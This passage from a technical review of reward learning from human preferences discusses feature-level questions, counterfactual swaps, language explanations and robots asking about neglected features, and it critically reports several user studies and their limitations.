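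A final reservation is that the learner chose the baseline's plain comparisons by volume removal, and information gain later proved better at choosing them. Rich queries would presumably benefit from information gain too, so it is hard to say whether the gap between the two kinds of query would shrink.

### Why people compared more consistently

In the pilot study, the researchers estimated the rationality coefficient for comparisons separately for each type of query and unexpectedly got 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for rich queries. If one drive's reward were half a unit higher than the other's, a person with a coefficient of 1.6 would pick the better drive 69% of the time, and a person with 5.65 would do so 94% of the time.

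Basu and colleagues offered two explanations. Thinking about the features may help people compare trajectories, and most pilot participants believed it did. Alternatively, the learner may have chosen easier pairs, since the two trajectories in each pair it picked for rich queries differed little overall and on only a few features.

If that second explanation is right, people may not have become more accurate at all. The coefficient measures accuracy relative to the size of the reward difference. Someone who picks the better drive 85% of the time when it is one unit better has a coefficient of about 1.7. If they are also right 85% of the time when it is only 0.3 units better, their coefficient is 5.8. An unchanged success rate on pairs with smaller differences could therefore produce a jump as large as the one the pilot found.

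There is good independent evidence that people choose more consistently when fewer features differ. In a health economics paper, *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Participants made 21 choices between two health states, each described by five attributes such as mobility and pain. In some versions of the survey, three of the five attributes were the same in both states.

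This overlap raised the consistency of people's choices by 33%, on a scale that works like the rationality coefficient, and cut the share of people who dropped out during the choices from 13.7% to 9.6%. Highlighting the attributes that differed, in addition to the overlap, raised consistency by 64%, but also led people to put more weight on severe health problems and less on moderate ones.

These gains are much smaller than the pilot's three-and-a-half-fold increase, so overlap alone probably does not explain the pilot result. Overlap also has a drawback, because the researcher learns nothing about the other three attributes from a choice that involves only two. Jonker and colleagues suspected that somewhat less overlap would work better overall.

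### Isolating features without asking about them

If pairs that differ on few features are easier to judge, a system could rely on them and skip the feature question. As the first example of two cars showed, a feature answer adds almost nothing when each car is better on just one feature. The table lists 0.45 bits for the feature answer on such a pair because the calculation treats it as a second, independent reading of the same preference.

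A score can favour such pairs directly. Bıyık and colleagues tried a penalty that is smaller when one feature differs much more than all the others, because people might find these pairs easier to interpret. They tested it only with simulated users, as part of their rule for when to stop asking.

Isolating features is hard because a car that drives faster usually also gets closer to other cars and turns less smoothly. Two methods from 2026 avoid this problem, one by changing the surroundings and the other by not using real behaviour.

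*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner change the scene as well as the robot's behaviour. The learner draws a varied set of possible weightings from its current belief and plans the best behaviour for each, much as Basu and colleagues did with their 19 reward functions. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of these behaviours. An outer search repeats this in different versions of the environment and keeps the most informative pair. For a delivery robot, for example, the system can change a street from grass to gravel. The same route then has different features, so the person's choice shows whether they had avoided it because of the grass or the distance.

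With ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for moving a cup across a table and 0.906 for delivery routes. A learner that always planned around its average belief levelled off at about 0.6. Choosing environments at random usually worked less well, although random behaviours in random environments were competitive on the delivery routes. People found these random behaviours hard to interpret.

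Tung and colleagues also tested the methods with 25 people, who answered only six questions per task with each method. The table gives the median correlation with the true reward and the median rating, out of seven, for how easy the questions were.

| Method | Cup on a table | Delivery route | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random behaviour in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
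| Planning around the average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

The difference between CRED and random environments on the table task was not statistically significant. The researchers also told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. This gave them a true reward to measure against, which Basu and colleagues lacked in their study of real users. However, people who have just read that electronics matter know which feature should decide their choice, and passengers with vaguer tastes may answer less reliably. The nested search takes a lot of computation, which could keep a person waiting between questions.

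In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use pairs of imagined outcomes instead of showing behaviour. A language model proposes a short list of measurable features and a plausible range for each, and the system creates the outcomes by drawing values from those ranges. For a pandemic, the question might be whether a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases is better than looser rules with more of them. The outcomes in a pair differ on at most two features, because the researchers thought this would make the differences easier to reason about.

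The system chooses the next pair by looking for disagreement among the weightings that fit the answers so far. When it assumes the answers contain no mistakes, it finds the weighting that most strongly favours each outcome and measures the distance between these weightings. If all the remaining weightings favour the same outcome, the pair scores zero.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, using 1,000 or 2,000 simulated answers. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real sequences of events, where 1 is a perfect match with the true ranking. With 2,000 noisy answers, the scores were 0.73 and 0.94 for two versions of the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 for two versions of the insulin task. The method needed no more answers than learners that compared real sequences, and often fewer.

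The scores depended heavily on the features, falling to between −0.42 and 0.44 when the system drew its imagined outcomes from the simulator's raw variables instead of the designed list. Many of those variables were irrelevant to the goal, but the system's search for disagreement kept selecting them because the answers had not yet determined their weights.

All the answers in these tests came from a reward function or a language model. Some of the imagined outcomes could never happen, such as a patient with perfect blood sugar who received almost no insulin, and a person may struggle to say whether they would prefer them. Two thousand questions is also far more than the 20 the students answered in the driving study.

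## Learning from the features people leave out of their explanations

A learner can also create new pairs and label them without asking anyone. Peng and colleagues do this using the features that people leave out when they explain a choice. Their system asks people which of two options they prefer, which is better on each feature, and, in their own words, which features mattered. If someone picks a mushroom for its colour and shape and doesn't mention its weight, the system treats weight as irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights and records the same preference for the new pair.

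### A loss that mixes two kinds of answer

The reward is again a weighted sum, but the system also has to learn what the person likes about each feature:

$$\hat R(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \theta_j\, \hat R_j(a^j)$$

Here $a^j$ is the value of feature $j$ for option $a$, such as "stinky" for smell. The function $\hat R_j$ turns that value into a score, and the weight $\theta_j$ sets how much that score counts. This form assumes that people's tastes can be broken down into preferences over separate features. Peng and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't care about bounciness, colour or size as such.

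Training adjusts the scores and weights to reduce a loss, a number for how badly the model predicts people's answers. For each answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For one pair of options, the total is

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{choice}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(\text{answer on feature } j)$$

and the system adds this up over all pairs. Both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model, with the total rewards for the choice and the scores $\hat R_j$ for each feature answer. The mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, which ignores the feature answers, to 1, which ignores the choice. (Peng and colleagues call it $\beta$, which stands for the rationality coefficient here.) They tried a range of values and found that 0.5 consistently worked best.

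Suppose the model gave the person's choice a 73% chance and gave their answers on two features chances of 60% and 90%. The loss is 0.31 for the choice and 0.51 and 0.11 for the feature answers, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the combined loss is 0.47. The feature answers contribute about twice as much as the choice despite the equal weighting, because there are two of them. With six features the imbalance can be larger.

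The feature answers train only the scores, because $\theta_j$ does not appear in their part of the loss. Someone who says that mushroom A has the better colour and B the better smell tells the learner which colour and smell they prefer, but not whether colour or smell matters more to them. The learner has to infer that from the overall choice. The loss as written also has no term for an answer of "no preference" on a feature, so the learner needs another way to infer that a feature doesn't matter.

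### What a swap says about the weights

In Peng and colleagues' example, each option has two features, which we can call poison and size. Option A has poison 0 and size 1, and option B has poison 10 and size 2. The person prefers A and says that poison was the important feature. The system keeps the poison values, swaps the sizes, and adds the result as a new pair in which A is still preferred. In the new pair, A has poison 0 and size 2, and B has poison 10 and size 1.

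Suppose that the reward is the sum of each value times its weight, that the weight on poison is −1, and that people choose without mistakes. The original choice then shows only that the weight on size is below 10. It could be −50, in which case the person chose A because it was smaller and poison hardly mattered. The swapped pair shows that the weight on size is also above −10, which limits how much size can matter in either direction.

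The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let $M$ be the preferred option's total advantage on the features the person mentioned, and $u_i$ its advantage on unmentioned feature $i$, which may be negative. A swap reverses the sign of $u_i$. If the preference holds for every combination of swaps, then

$$M > |u_1| + |u_2| + \dots + |u_m|$$

This is a stronger conclusion than that of Basu and colleagues, who inferred only that a named feature probably contributed more than each of the others. Suppose speed contributes 0.5 to a preference and two other features contribute 0.3 each. Speed is the right answer to "which feature mattered most?", but it does not outweigh the other two combined, which contribute 0.6. Designers who want to use swaps should therefore ask for every feature that mattered, not just the main one.

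Because the learner allows for noisy choices, a swap influences the learned weights without strictly constraining them. Every pair that pushes an unmentioned feature's weight up has a counterpart that pushes it down, and the loss over the whole set is lowest when that weight is zero.

The number of extra pairs grows quickly. If $m$ unmentioned features differ between the two options, each can be swapped or not, which gives $2^m$ combinations, one of which is the original pair. One answer therefore yields up to $2^m - 1$ new pairs:

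| Unmentioned features that differ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pairs | 1 | 3 | 7 | 31 | 127 |

These pairs all come from one remark, so they are not independent evidence. They also give more influence to people who mention fewer features. With six features that all differ, someone who mentions one feature produces 32 training pairs including the original, and someone who mentions five produces two. Because the loss adds up all pairs, the first person's answer counts 16 times as much unless the designer corrects for this. If someone forgets to mention a feature that mattered, the learner receives many wrong labels.

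### Irrelevant here, or irrelevant in general

A person choosing between flights that cost $200 and $205 probably won't mention the price. It would be safe to infer that swapping the two prices wouldn't change the choice, but not that the person would pay $900.

Peng and colleagues considered both inferences. If an unmentioned feature is irrelevant in general, the system can give it any value in the new pairs. If it is irrelevant only in this context, the system can use only the two values the person saw. They chose the second, more cautious assumption and left comparing the two for later work. Their mushrooms had six features with three possible values each, so when a person mentions one feature, the first assumption allows 243 settings of the other five for each mushroom, or about 59,000 pairs. The second allows at most 31 new pairs, made by swapping the two mushrooms' values.

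The cautious version still pulls the weight towards zero, though only weakly when the difference is small, such as $5. Merker and colleagues instead set the feature's coefficient to zero for one question and leave the learner's belief about its weight unchanged. The person may therefore still care about the feature a great deal.

*Masked IRL* (2025) is closer to the general inference. People give a robot demonstrations and an instruction, and a language model marks which parts of the robot's surroundings the instruction makes irrelevant. Training then penalises changes in the reward when those parts change. The inference applies for as long as the instruction does, so a mistake affects everything the robot learns from that instruction.

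### Mushrooms with one, three or six features that matter

Peng and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people who chose between mushrooms. The features were texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The researchers created rewards in which one, three or all six features mattered, with two random rewards of each type, and compared four ways of learning:

- comparisons alone;
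- comparisons and an answer on each feature;
- comparisons and swaps;
- all three together.

The paper reports the probability that the learned reward gave to the truly best mushroom. The full method learned accurate rewards from the fewest comparisons for all three types of reward, and comparisons alone did worst. Feature answers and swaps each helped on their own, especially when there were few comparisons. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The paper shows these results as learning curves and does not quantify the gain.

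The link with sparse rewards arises because sparser rewards allow more extra pairs. When one feature matters, up to five can be swapped, and two random mushrooms yield about 12 extra pairs on average. When all six matter and the person mentions all of them, there is nothing to swap. Peng and colleagues still report that swaps helped with all three types. This may be because they drew the weights at random from −2 to 2, including zero, so some features that were supposed to matter may not have.

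The simulation was also ideal for the method because the simulated people never made mistakes and mentioned exactly the features that affected the reward. Any feature they left out was therefore irrelevant, both here and in general.

To test the method on real language, Peng and colleagues used an existing dataset about booking flights. Each flight had eight features: its price, its arrival time before a meeting, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop and a yes-or-no feature for each of four airlines. People had seen randomly generated rewards and described them in remarks such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 marked which of the eight features each description mentioned. Over 20 rewards, the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone.

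This shows that a language model can extract the relevant features from messy text well enough for the method to work. But the people were describing rewards the researchers had given them, and the comparisons followed from the same rewards. Swaps can also produce options that could not exist. If one flight is with American and the other with Delta, and the person mentions only American, swapping the Delta feature puts one flight on both airlines and the other on neither. A weighted sum can easily score such a flight, but a more complex model may not be able to. Peng and colleagues note that swaps would be even harder for text, where a system cannot easily exchange a feature such as the toxicity of two answers.

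### Thirty-six people and the cost of extra questions

In the final experiment, 36 online participants did the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question. One group compared mushrooms, another also compared them on each feature, and the third did both and described what mattered. Everyone learned to read a reward function and calculate how tasty a mushroom was, then compared 30 pairs, five for each of six rewards.

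As in the simulation, the full method learned the best rewards, and the gains were largest when few features mattered. The effect on the participants was less expected. The table compares the two groups who answered extra questions with the group who only compared mushrooms.

| Compared with comparisons alone | Feature answers | Feature answers and a description |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
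| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Neither group differed significantly from the first in how accurately they felt they could communicate the best mushroom.

Peng and colleagues conclude that it is more natural to describe the important features than to give feedback on every one. That is plausible, but the group who wrote descriptions also answered the feature questions, so they had more to do than the group who found the task harder. With 12 different people in each group, the result could reflect differences between the people rather than the tasks. A test this small could also easily miss a real increase in effort. The safest reading is that asking about every feature adds effort, and that the study did not detect a further increase from writing the description.

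As in Tung and colleagues' study, the researchers told participants what to prefer. People with their own preferences may care about more features than the sparse rewards included.

### Reasons in free text for robots

Robotics researchers who use people's written reasons differ in what they infer from the features a person doesn't mention. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, infer nothing from these omissions. Their participants watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot crossing a corridor among three people, chose one clip from each pair and could then write why. GPT-4 matched each explanation to up to three features: distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. It also judged whether the robot had done well on each matched feature and whether the feature's value was high or low.

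The system then looked for the moment in the preferred clip that best fitted the remark. If someone praised the robot for keeping its distance, this was the moment when it was farthest from people. An extra term in the loss raised the reward there. Criticism lowered the reward at the matching moment. If a person left the box blank, the system used only the comparison.

In Holk and colleagues' study, each participant compared 20 pairs. Twenty participants could also add text, and another 20 gave only comparisons. The robot trained with text levelled off at a reward just above 0.8, and the one trained on comparisons alone at about 0.6. When participants who could add text had a preference, they explained it 61% of the time, so most people will give reasons at least sometimes. Holk and colleagues compared the robots by their reward in the simulator and did not ask participants to judge the result.

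They also checked GPT-4 against a human reader. It identified the right features in 86% of cases, but the person had never mentioned 11.5% of the features it reported. These invented features are a serious problem in Holk and colleagues' method because they change the reward. In Peng and colleagues' method, they would only prevent some useful swaps, and overlooking a feature the person did mention would be the more serious error. A designer should therefore tune the language model differently for the two methods.

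Yang and colleagues ask people how a single robot movement could be better. They train a neural network to represent movements and sentences as vectors in the same space, so that adding the sentence's vector to the movement's gives the vector of an imagined, improved movement. During training, they assume that the person prefers the improved movement to the original.

It also compares the remark with others the person could have made. If the person asked for more distance from the stove, the learner assumes this would improve the movement more than, for example, going faster. This is a weaker inference than Peng and colleagues', because speed may still matter a lot. Using both assumptions worked better than using either alone.

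Ten people used the language method to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan, and they also taught it through comparisons. In a survey, they rated the language method 23.9% higher on average. They also spent 11.3% less time on each question with it, even though they had to type, probably because they watched one movement instead of two. Nine of the ten called the language method time-efficient, while only one said this of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with six for the language method). The system could only handle remarks about objects included in its earlier training.

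Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, continued this work by using information gain to choose which movement to show. In another study with ten people, this raised participants' scores by 8.3% compared with choosing movements at random.

**Remarks that accompany a correction.** Someone who says "slow down near schools" probably leaves out lane position because they are happy with it, not because it doesn't matter. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a driving system. A driver nudges the steering wheel and says, for example, "Stay far from the cones!" The nudge alone is ambiguous because it also changes the car's distance from puddles and its position in the lane.

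A language model marks the features that the remark is about, and a second model call estimates how much their weights should change and how uncertain that estimate is. The system then updates its belief about the weights, starting with a variance for each feature proportional to $r_i + \epsilon$, where $r_i$ is 1 for a feature the driver mentioned and 0 for one they did not, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the same evidence moves the weight of an unmentioned feature only about a hundredth as far, so the weight stays near its current value instead of moving towards zero.

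In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this approach cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from nudges alone or using simpler rules to combine nudges with language. In two user studies, participants found the system significantly easier to understand and more collaborative than the alternatives, and preferred the behaviour it learned.

The systems by Holk and colleagues and Abi Nader and colleagues match remarks to a fixed list of features. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators instead write their own criteria, such as speed or hygiene, and say which of two movements is better on each. One reward model takes the text of the criterion as an input, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same. Annotators do not give an overall preference, and the learner infers nothing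 from criteria they leave out.

For a robot that moved toast onto a plate, annotators used 41 different labels and judged about five criteria per pair. If people have that many criteria in mind, their rewards may be less sparse than those for which swaps help most. Across four real tasks, robots trained this way beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per task for each method.

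Some of that gain probably comes from having more answers. In two simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues also tested the standard method with as many comparisons as their own. When the robot had to put objects in the right containers, the standard method then succeeded 79% of the time and theirs 84%, a difference within the margin of error. The difference remained large when the robot had to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg after seeing quick placements only on the left. Separate criteria let it combine the speed of one set of examples with the target of the other. The researchers collected the preferences themselves, so these results are weaker evidence of how ordinary users would cope.

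**Ignoring what the reason leaves out.** A neural network that learns from camera images has no list of features whose values it could swap. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found a way to draw a similar inference for such networks. Suppose a robot sees only large red boxes and small blue ones, and a person always prefers that it pick up the large red box. The comparisons alone cannot show whether size or colour matters, but the person can make this clear by giving a reason, such as "because the box is larger".

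Their system turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal space and splits each movement's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. The part along the direction has to explain the preference. In the strict version, the remainder must give both movements the same reward. In the looser version, it only has to explain less of the difference in reward than the part along the direction does, which resembles the inequality that a full set of swaps implies.

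Hwang and colleagues tested this by changing a misleading cue after training. In one simulated task, a robot pushed an object, and the background colour matched the preferred movements during training. After they switched the colours, a reward learned from comparisons alone picked the better movement 23% of the time, worse than chance. The strict version picked it 71% of the time and the looser one 79%. In a separate test with cubes, giving reasons for only a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy from 54% to 78%.

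Hwang and colleagues also adapted Peng and colleagues' feature loss as a baseline. When the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes whose colours had been switched, the baseline scored 62%, against 60% for comparisons alone and 82% for the strict version. The adaptation left out swaps, so this result doesn't show how swaps would have performed. A program supplied all the reasons, and for the more varied tasks it picked them by each feature's signed contribution to the reward. Real people's reasons may be vaguer, and Hwang and colleagues list noisy reasons and tests on real robots among the remaining problems.

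## When the robot names the feature it is unsure about

In most of the methods so far, a person names a feature and the system works out what the answer implies. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature instead. It checks the person's demonstrations for a feature they may have neglected and tells the person, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop." The person then demonstrates the task again with the laptop in mind. Cakmak and Thomaz had treated requests for demonstrations and questions about features as separate types, but this request has elements of both.

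Someone guiding a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee might pass a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. Survey researchers face the same ambiguity. People who answer choice surveys often ignore some attributes, and *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* explains that either the attribute doesn't matter to them or they are simplifying a hard task. It leaves developing better models to separate the two reasons to future research.

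The separate rationality coefficients that Merker and colleagues use for each feature can represent both cases. The probability that a person demonstrates movement $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

The demonstrations depend only on the product of $\beta_i$ and $w_i$, which is zero both for a person who doesn't care ($w_i = 0$) and for one who wasn't paying attention ($\beta_i = 0$). A standard learner uses one coefficient for all the features, so it can only fit the varying distances with a low weight on the laptop.

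### Finding the neglected feature

People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady, so the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. What counts as a lot of variation differs between features, so the researchers simulated a demonstrator for every possible combination of attended features, repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each, and recorded the variance of each feature when the demonstrator was and wasn't attending to it.

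The robot compares a real person's variance with these two reference distributions. If the observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely under neglect as under attention, and neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 8/9, or about 89%. The robot does this for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. The calculation assumes that the variances are independent given which features the person attended to, which the researchers acknowledge is often untrue.

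Features that don't matter, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary a lot. The robot therefore first asks a language model, GPT-5.2, about each feature. It instructs the model to answer "yes" only if a typical person would expect that ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and "no" if this is unclear. Removing four irrelevant features from a list of eight also cuts the number of possible sets from 256 to 16.

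In simulation, the person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then up to five more. The robot learned faster when it asked about the features it had flagged than when it asked about random ones, and nearly as fast as when its requests were based on the true answer. Height above the table was an exception. Movements that did well on the other three features often happened to stay low too, so the robot had little to gain from asking about height.

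### Asking twelve people to demonstrate again

Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. Each participant tried all three versions and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The earlier demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one task and a nearby person in the other. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well it could detect which feature had been neglected.

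The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the movements the robot would choose, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. The reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked, and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour. The difference was statistically significant but small.

Nearly all of the effect depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, the learner gave that feature a high coefficient in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old, and did the reverse for the other features. Without this weighting, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three versions, the differences between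 them were no longer significant.

The robot can do one half of the weighting without naming a feature. Once it has worked out that the old demonstrations neglected the laptop, it can discount them on that feature regardless of what it tells the person. Merker and colleagues switched the two halves on and off together, so their study cannot show how much each contributed.

When the robot named a feature, most people reported emphasising it, whereas those who watched the robot's current behaviour often misjudged what was wrong with it. People who were told the feature also became less careful about the others. In the task about the person, their laptop distances varied 3.4 times as much between participants as when the robot only asked for a demonstration.

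Participants disagreed about what the request meant. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than before. Others stayed as far away as they could. The spread in laptop distance across participants doubled, while the average barely changed. Naming a feature draws people's attention to it, but this wording did not say whether closer or farther was better.

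Naming the feature did not make demonstrating feel easier, since participants still had to push the arm through the same motion. Five preferred having the robot name the feature, five preferred seeing what the robot would do, and two preferred the plain request. One participant who liked watching the robot said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from scratch.

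### Correcting the belief before asking

Another demonstration is a lot to ask of someone who has already struggled to show the robot what they want. In their second paper, published in October, Merker and colleagues kept the diagnosis but followed it with comparisons. The learner first turns the demonstrations into a belief about the weights, and then edits the belief according to the type of feature:

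| Type of feature | Example | Belief before the first comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Keeping the cup upright | Unchanged from the demonstrations |
| Poorly taught | Distance to the laptop | Centred on zero and spread wide |
| Irrelevant | Distance to the apple | Centred on zero and narrow |

The edit makes the learner most uncertain about the laptop, so a search for the pair of movements with the highest information gain favours movements that differ in their distance from the laptop. Without the edit, the learner would start out fairly confident that the laptop doesn't matter, and the person would need to give several answers to correct that.

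The language model judges each feature ten times, and the more often it votes "irrelevant", the narrower the learner's belief about an irrelevant feature. The learner sets the precision of that belief (one over the variance) by multiplying the share of "irrelevant" votes by the typical precision of its belief about the well-taught features. If the typical precision is 25, which means a standard deviation of 0.2, ten votes out of ten give the same standard deviation and seven out of ten give 0.24. Even after a unanimous vote, the comparisons can therefore still show that the feature matters.

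The tests used simulated people in two settings, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Averaged across 20 combinations of setting and neglected features, the corrected belief gave a reward 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove setting, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide because this was the best of many cases.

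Holding only the irrelevant features near zero also helped, but less, so much of the gain came from removing the misleading evidence about neglected features. After ten comparisons, a real arm carrying a knife across a kitchen passed much closer to a cat with the standard learner if the demonstrations had neglected the cat, but kept its distance with the corrected learner.

### Telling people what to attend to

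The second change was a prompt before the comparisons: "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories." The learner then assumes that the person looked only at the named feature, and sets the coefficients of all the others to zero:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \bigl(\phi_i(\xi_A) - \phi_i(\xi_B)\bigr)\right)}$$

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features (2020)* had already proposed that people compare options using only the features that stand out in a given pair, and showed that this can lead to circular preferences even in someone with a consistent overall ranking. In the robot's case, the prompt is supposed to determine which features people use.

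Suppose a person's weights are 0.4 on distance from the laptop and 0.6 on keeping the cup upright, and the coefficient is 5. Movement A is one unit farther from the laptop, and movement B keeps the cup one unit more upright. The person would choose A 27% of the time if they considered both features, but 88% of the time if they considered only distance from the laptop. The learner has to account for the prompt, because otherwise it would treat a choice of A as evidence that distance from the laptop matters more to the person than keeping the cup upright.

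In simulation, the prompt helped for the first few comparisons when the demonstrations had neglected one feature, but the reward then declined. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, the prompt made little difference. Adding it to standard active learning lowered the robot's final reward in all four groups of tests.

Answers about the laptop alone never show how the laptop trades off against anything else. The learner also limits the overall size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, to 1, so raising one weight eventually lowers the others. For example, if the correct weights are four equal values of 0.5, they already reach the limit. If the learner's estimate for the laptop drifts up to 0.8, the other three can be at most 0.35 each if they stay equal, and the robot will give up too much uprightness for distance from the laptop. Prompted answers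 cannot correct this mistake because the learner interprets them as if the person ignored every other feature. For the same reason, they cannot remove false weights on irrelevant features, which is why the prompt worked badly with standard active learning.

Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the neglected feature becomes clear, but they did not test this. It would be easy to simulate. It is harder to know when to widen attention and whether changing instructions would confuse people.

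### Twelve people and four versions of the question

In the October study, another 12 people compared movements of a robot carrying coffee. Each tried all four combinations of belief (standard or corrected) and instructions (with or without the prompt), and answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. A simulated person had provided the earlier demonstrations, and the robot again knew for certain which feature that simulated person had neglected.

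The corrected belief and the prompt each raised the reward significantly, by about the same amount, and combining them worked best. Real people have trouble watching four features at once, which probably explains why the prompt helped them but not the simulated people. The simulated people attended equally well to every feature without help, so a prompt could only take information away.

| Belief | Prompt | Workload, out of 100 | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
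|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The prompt significantly reduced workload and made the questions easier to understand and answer. Correcting the belief had no effect on workload, but it improved what the robot learned. The differences in ranking were not significant, and the prompt did not significantly improve people's sense that the questions covered what mattered.

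Some participants felt constrained by the prompt. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors", and another liked balancing the features personally. These comments point to a mismatch between the prompt, which asks people to focus on one feature, and the learner's model, which assumes they ignore the rest.

This could seriously mislead the learner. Someone who hears the prompt but still weighs both features in the example above would choose B 73% of the time, to protect the coffee. The learner would treat that choice as evidence about the laptop alone. If it initially assigned equal probability to the person wanting the cup near the laptop or far from it, with a weight of 0.4 either way, one choice of B would raise the probability of "near" to 88%.

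Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of prompted comparisons with that of demonstrations from the earlier study, which people gave after hearing the feature's name. Physical demand was far lower for comparisons, at 3.8 out of 100 against 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but this difference was not significant and mostly disappeared when the researchers left out physical demand.

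### When the diagnosis is wrong

Both user studies gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the evidence on wrong diagnoses comes from simulations. If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it resets that weight to zero and loses what the person taught it. In the October simulations, this lowered the reward before the first comparison, and the reward stayed lower until the answers had replaced the lost information. The opposite mistake may be harder to notice, because a robot that treats a neglected feature as well taught keeps the misleading weight and has no reason to ask about it.

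The language model can also filter out the wrong features. *Masked IRL* measured how accurately GPT-4o marked the parts of a robot's surroundings that were relevant to an instruction. Precision is the share of marked parts that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant parts that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 0.79 | 1.00 |
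| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a model that saw a demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, the model included every relevant part and some irrelevant ones. This is the safer kind of error, since it leads only to an unnecessary question. With vague instructions, the model also missed about a tenth of what mattered. In a separate test, where the instructions were not deliberately vague, deleting every part the model labelled irrelevant worked badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, probably because the learner could not recover a part that had been wrongly removed. Penalising the learner for relying on those parts worked much better. This favours the October method, which holds such features near zero, over the May method, which drops them from the diagnosis.

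Neither method handles unusual preferences well, because the prompt asks what a typical person would consider necessary. Someone with a severe apple allergy may care a lot about keeping their cup away from the apple. The May robot would never ask about this, and the October robot would start by assuming it hardly mattered.

The feature may also be missing from the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior (2026)* describes a system that lets people correct the list by talking to the robot. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop, broadens it to all electronics and removes an irrelevant bowl. The system then learns each feature's weight from demonstrations. Twelve participants rated it significantly better at understanding their intent than one system that could only add features and another that could only remove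 them. But the system ignores how strongly a remark is worded, so "stay even further away" does not raise the laptop's weight. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

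## Rankings and bounds in place of exact weights

People are often sure how they rank attributes by importance but unsure of the exact weights. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, give the example of a hiring committee whose members disagree about the weights but agree on which qualities matter more than others. Decision analysts can work with that ranking alone. They consider every weighting that fits what the person has said, called the admissible weight set, and check whether one option is best under all of them.

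In this field, weights are positive and add up to one. Analysts usually score each option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, as Tiwari and colleagues did with portfolios, so ranking the attributes means ranking the importance of their ranges. A higher score is always better, so a cheap phone scores high on price.

### How much a ranking settles

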